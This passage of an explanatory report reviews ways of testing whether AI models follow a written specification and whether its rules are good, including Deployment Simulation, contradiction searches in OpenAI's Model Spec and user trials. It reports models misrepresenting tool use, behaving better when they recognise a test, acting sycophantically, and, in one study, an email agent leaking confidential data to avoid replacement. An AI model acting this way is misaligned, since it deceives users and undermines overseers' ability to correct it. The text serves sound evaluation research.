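The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools roughly three times as often as GPT-5.2. But it predicted a slight fall in emotional reliance, one of the problems OpenAI had faced in 2025, and the rate rose two and a half times. Its forecast was also too low by a factor of 21 for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while presenting this as a search. The 92% figure includes neither of these errors.

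The researchers' main hypothesis was that the forecasts would be more accurate overall than assuming that nothing would change. The results did not support it. The simulation did better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, about what chance would give. It did do better on behaviours whose rates changed a lot, but a developer does not know before a release which those will be.

Better engineering might remove many of the largest errors. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own users in the simulator, and the results still differed from its real behaviour, so the simulator was not reproducing ChatGPT faithfully. They estimate that with a perfect copy of ChatGPT, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5.

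Agents are harder to simulate because what they do depends on files and websites that keep changing. OpenAI had another model imitate the tools that its employees' coding agents had used, then asked a model to pick the real session from pairs of real and simulated ones. When the imitating model could consult the original session, the code and records of similar tool responses, the model picking between sessions chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

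Models can often recognise a test, and may behave better when they do. The method also appears to reduce this problem. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and nearly all of the conventional tests.

OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. If 800 million people each sent one message a week, behaviour just below that rate would still occur almost 4,000 times a week. OpenAI therefore continues to use tests designed to provoke rare failures.

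### Why faster forecasts say little about correctness

Deployment Simulation counts behaviour that OpenAI has already defined as undesired. If that definition is mistaken, even an accurate forecast will count the wrong behaviour. The search for new kinds of misbehaviour is more open, but the person or model searching still needs some idea of what misbehaviour is. The method therefore provides faster evidence about whether a model follows its specification, but little evidence about whether the specification is correct.

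It can also miss faults that a specification already prohibits. Sycophancy is not among the 20 behaviours OpenAI tracked for GPT-5.4. If OpenAI had used the same list in April 2025, the method would have produced no forecast of sycophancy, HH's main fault, although the open-ended search might have found it. Because each simulation stops after one reply, it also cannot show whether the user believed the reply, acted on it or later regretted it.

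### Finding contradictions in the text

A developer can find some faults in a specification without releasing or even training a model. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) searched OpenAI's August 2026 Model Spec for pairs of rules that no reply could satisfy together.

They first divided the document into 405 rules, recording when each applies, what it requires and its level of authority. They then sorted related rules into 32 groups. Each group contained rules of a single level because, under the Model Spec, higher-level rules already override lower ones. Claude Opus 5 examined every group five times. To report a conflict, it had to describe a concrete situation in which two rules applied, explain why no reply could satisfy both, and show that nothing else in the document resolved the conflict.

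This produced 13 candidates, of which two human reviewers confirmed five. The total cost was $55.62. Without the strict requirements for reporting a conflict, the model reported 221 in the same groups, and reviewers confirmed only three. When the researchers gave the model the whole document and asked for contradictions, it reported 16. None was real, usually because the model had overlooked an exception a few lines away.

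In one confirmed case, a developer wants a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" to feed into another program. One rule requires the assistant to return only the translation, while another requires it to point out false premises. A model can't do both, so conformance tests would penalise it whichever rule it followed.

Another case involves the rule against sycophancy. A user describes behaviour that puts her child at risk and asks the assistant to say she isn't a bad mother. The Model Spec allows some politeness to avoid worsening a person's concerns about their self-image, but it also forbids flattery. This is a weaker contradiction than the one in the translation case, because a model that declines to reassure her breaks neither rule. But the text leaves unclear how far kindness may go, so a developer training a model on it would have to decide.

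OpenAI's Model Spec team responded positively to the five reports and began discussing them internally. Nobody knows how many contradictions the search missed. The search also cannot detect a rule that is consistently wrong, and neither can tests derived from a specification.

Zhang and colleagues, whose judges often disagreed about what the Model Spec required, had earlier looked for faults in the text by observing how models behave. They started from 3,307 values that Claude models express in ordinary use, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had models write requests that forced a choice between the two values in each pair. This yielded more than 410,000 scenarios. Twelve models from four companies answered them, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value.

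The researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the twelve models' scores and counted 1.5 or more as high. If six models scored 6 and six scored 0, the standard deviation would be about 3. Most of the models were substantially divided on more than 70,000 of a varied set of 300,000 scenarios. The researchers examined some of the scenarios closely, and many of these exposed a conflict in the Model Spec, such as the one between assuming users have good intentions and withholding information that might be dangerous.

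Others exposed a lack of detail. When a user in a dangerous situation asked how to build weapons for self-defence, all five OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items. Some suggested safer ways to stay protected, while others offered no alternative, yet the judges found every reply compliant. Zhang and colleagues see this as a gap in the specification. The difference could matter a lot to the user, even if, as a developer might argue, a specification needn't rank every acceptable answer.

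Xie and colleagues object that disagreement between models is only indirect evidence about a text. Models may differ because of their training, and nobody outside OpenAI knows which version of the Model Spec a given model was trained on. If every model resolves a contradiction the same way, there is no disagreement to notice. These objections are sound, but the behavioural test can reveal vague wording, which a search for strict contradictions is not designed to find.

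Real conversations can show which ambiguities come up in practice. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) uses them to find ambiguities in the written definitions that people and models use to label conversations. Models from different companies apply the definitions to real conversations. When their labels differ, an automated step traces the disagreement to a particular passage and drafts a correction for a person to approve. A developer could revise a model specification in the same way, using deployment data to clarify a rule without judging the rule by users' approval.

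### Comparing two versions of a rule

To learn whether a clear and consistent rule is also a good one, a developer has to vary the rule and see how the change affects people. Researchers have done each of these separately, but no published study seems to have done both together.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) come closest on the specification side in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They wrote three specifications around the same five rules. One stated only the rules, one also explained the reasons for them, and one divided them into many subrules and was as long as the version with reasons. They trained copies of two Qwen models on each specification, using equal amounts of material. Each model then acted as a company's email agent that learns it may be replaced and can try to prevent this, for example by leaking confidential data.

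Both longer specifications produced better behaviour than the bare rules. One of the Qwen models reinterpreted its own safety policies to justify a harmful action 20% of the time with the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons. This supports Anthropic's decision to explain its rules to Claude. But the experiment used the same five rules throughout, so it compared only ways of presenting them, and it measured behaviour in a test, not in deployment.

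Comparing documents that differ in substance may not produce a clear winner. *MedConstBench* (2026) tested ten models on problems in medical ethics under four constitutions. The choice of constitution noticeably affected how well models respected patients' autonomy and treated people fairly, but hardly affected how well they served the patient's good, where scores were already high. No constitution improved scores on every principle, so someone would still have to decide which principles mattered more.

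Several trials have each varied one kind of chatbot behaviour and followed users for weeks. In the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, the sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots had identical instructions about tone, formatting and style. They differed only in how to respond to the user's views, so the trial in effect compared three versions of a rule about agreement.

The 2024 trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab is a less precise example. It compared an engaging voice with a neutral one. According to Fang and colleagues, the instructions for the engaging voice began by calling it "delightful, spirited, and captivating", and the instructions for the neutral voice began by calling it "formal, composed, and efficient". OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that the engaging voice did not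 lead to worse outcomes than the neutral one. However, the instructions changed warmth, formality and conciseness together, so a harmful effect of one could have cancelled out a helpful effect of another.

Many rules concern how much of something a model should do, and testing only two versions may miss the best amount. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered the internal activity of a Llama model to create five versions that were more or less inclined to behave like a friend, from cold and formal to very warm. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one version each and had them talk with it every weekday for four weeks.

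People found the moderately friendly versions the most appealing and also became most attached to them, so a company that tuned friendliness by ratings would have settled near the level that created the most attachment. On average, users of the friendlier versions were 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended than users of the colder versions, but they did not rate the friendlier versions as more helpful. Four weeks of conversations brought no detectable benefit to psychological or social health.

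OpenAI could test a change to its rule on real-world ties in much the same way. It could start by putting each version of the rule into a system prompt, which requires no retraining. If the result looked important, OpenAI would need to repeat the experiment with trained models, because a model may follow a rule in its prompt differently from one it learned in training.

Such a test could be much smaller if it analysed only the users whose replies the new rule changes. Suppose the rule changes the replies that 1% of users receive and improves some outcome for them by 0.2 standard deviations. Averaged over all users, the improvement is only 0.002. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations, each group needs about 15.7/d² users, or 3.9 million here. But the developer could generate replies under both rules for everyone in the test, show each user only the reply for their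 group, and analyse only the users for whom the two replies differed. It would then need about 390 such users per group, which it could find among 39,000 users per group. The method behind Deployment Simulation, which has a second model answer the same message, makes it possible to identify these users.

### Waiting longer and asking again

A long-term holdout group consists of randomly chosen users who keep the old version for months after everyone else gets the new one. A company can compare the two groups after a year, when slow effects have had time to appear. If OpenAI had held back 0.3% of its 800 million weekly users in late 2025, the group would have contained 2.4 million people, about enough to detect a 10% rise in the share of users showing signs of psychosis or mania.

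The main difficulty with a holdout is that models change often. To test a rule for a year, a developer would have to maintain two versions of each new model, one for each version of the rule. It would also be wrong to withhold a rule that the developer had good reason to think prevented serious harm. And like an ordinary A/B test, a holdout would not reveal losses that affect both groups equally.

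No developer appears to have published results from a long-term holdout for a rule in its specification. Academic trials have used shorter equivalents. Ibrahim and colleagues kept a group without a chatbot for three weeks, and Kirk and colleagues had 1,506 people talk with a model once and return a month later. OpenAI or Anthropic could run such a trial for a year more easily than a university could, because their users don't need to be paid to keep using the product.

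Asking the same users for a second rating would be much cheaper. For *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that does this. For example, a user who asks ChatGPT for travel advice rates the conversation straight away. If the extension later detects a related event, such as a booking confirmation email, it prompts the user to reconsider the rating.

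Eight people used the extension for two weeks and rated 71 of 182 conversations a second time. When they changed their trust ratings, they usually lowered them, often because they had checked the advice against other sources. The finding is tentative because so few people took part, and a two-week study could not capture regrets that take months to appear. But the study shows that a company can time its question by an event and not just a date, for example by asking about a holiday after the user has booked one.

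Kirk and colleagues provide stronger evidence that early ratings mislead. Their participants rated the model after every conversation. At first, people found the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. An A/B test that ended on the first day would have overstated the lasting appeal of friendliness nearly threefold.

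Late ratings have their own bias, because people who had a bad experience may have stopped using the product and may ignore a request for feedback. A developer would need to contact a random sample of users, including those who had left, and report how many answered. It should also keep late ratings out of training, because although they would be harder to exploit than an instant thumbs-up, a model could still learn to give bad advice that people remember fondly.

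### Predictions written before a rule changes

A company that measures many outcomes can usually find one that makes its decision look good. If a new rule had no effect and the company checked 20 independent outcomes at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Choosing the outcome in advance removes the temptation to pick a favorable one later. It also makes the company state its goal, which provides the standard of correctness that OpenAI's three criteria for the Model Spec lack.

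When OpenAI decided to prohibit white lies in April 2025, it could have predicted, for example, that users would rate the model slightly lower for comfort in the first week, but that after two months more of them would say they could believe its praise. It could also have said that it would reconsider the rule if trust had not risen by then. A slight early fall in ratings would then have been expected, so it would not have been a reason to drop the rule.

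Deployment Simulation shows the value of this discipline, although it forecasts a model's behaviour rather than a rule's effects. Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulator and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. They later found and corrected an error that had favoured their method, in which one of GPT-5.2's rates was entered as 74 instead of 267.7.

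Because the hypotheses and scoring method were already public, readers can see that the main hypothesis failed with both sets of forecasts. The 92% figure alone would give a much more favorable impression. OpenAI does not appear to have published a comparable prediction about how a change to the Model Spec would affect users.

### Objections that can stop a launch

Some of the best evidence about HH came from people who had talked to it and thought something was wrong. Experts can give their impressions before a launch and notice faults that nobody has thought to measure. Their impressions are also hard to corrupt by optimisation, because there is no score to raise. In May 2025 OpenAI promised to let such impressions block a launch even when A/B tests looked good.

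An expert's objection to a model may only reflect taste. Staff used to one model may dislike any change, and a company that gave each of them a veto would release very little. As a reasonable compromise, the objector could name the rule that the model seems to break, and the company could test that claim before it decides.

OpenAI could have tested HH by taking recent conversations in which users asked for feedback, having both HH and GG answer them, and counting the flattering replies. If the true rates were 10% for GG and 15% for HH, about 680 replies from each model would have given an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Managers could then have considered a measurement of the experts' vague concern about tone alongside the A/B results. If the test found no difference, the experts might still be right about something harder to count, so the company should record their objection and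 check it against what happens after the launch.

### Evidence that outsiders can check

Developers hold nearly all the evidence discussed so far, and they have an interest in how it looks. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether outsiders could run Deployment Simulation themselves. They replaced OpenAI's private data with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, shared with users' consent.

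Williams and colleagues found that forecasts for three GPT-5 models were wrong by an average factor of 2.44 when based on 100,000 WildChat conversations, compared with 1.75 when based on recent private data. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave more, they were right 63.9% of the time. This accuracy is good enough to suggest where to look, but not to rank two similar models with confidence.

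The public data are weakest where the risks may be greatest. The errors were about 37 times larger for agent-related misbehaviour than for other misbehaviour. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations contained at most two user messages, so they can provide little evidence about the long conversations in which ChatGPT's safeguards weakened. Sheahan and Carroll call on AI companies to help build newer public collections and check them against private data.

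Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. The ranking closely matched one from a separate test developed at Anthropic. They acknowledge that both tests may simply be measuring general quality. GPT-5.4 might also favour other OpenAI models.

In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan proposes that developers publish more of what they know. They would:

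- include a test for every behaviour in the specification in each system card, or explain why there isn't one;
- regularly publish results on how well models follow the specification after release;
- compile serious violations, with an account of how the company investigated and fixed each one;
- describe how they keep models in line with the specification, for example who is responsible and which measurements could trigger a rollback.

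The second proposal would especially help with interpreting complaints, because outsiders could see whether a model was following a rule when the complaints arose. The forecasts from Deployment Simulation could help here, and Williams and colleagues suggest that developers publish them in system cards, along with how accurate they turned out to be.

Chan acknowledges that outsiders may be unable to verify what a company reports, that some details would help competitors or attackers, and that a score of 95% may mean little if nobody knows how hard the behaviour is to instil. The proposals are also almost entirely about conformance. To provide evidence on correctness, companies would also have to publish comparisons between rules, including those in which their preferred rule did worse.

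Publishing scores could even make specifications worse. Chan warns that a company under pressure to show high conformance might make its rules vaguer or leave out the difficult ones. OpenAI could raise its score on the haiku by replacing the duty to give constructive criticism with a duty to be "appropriately supportive", which both of its sample replies might satisfy. Outsiders could partly guard against this because the Model Spec is public. They can compare its versions, give several judges the same replies and see whether the judges still agree on which ones comply.
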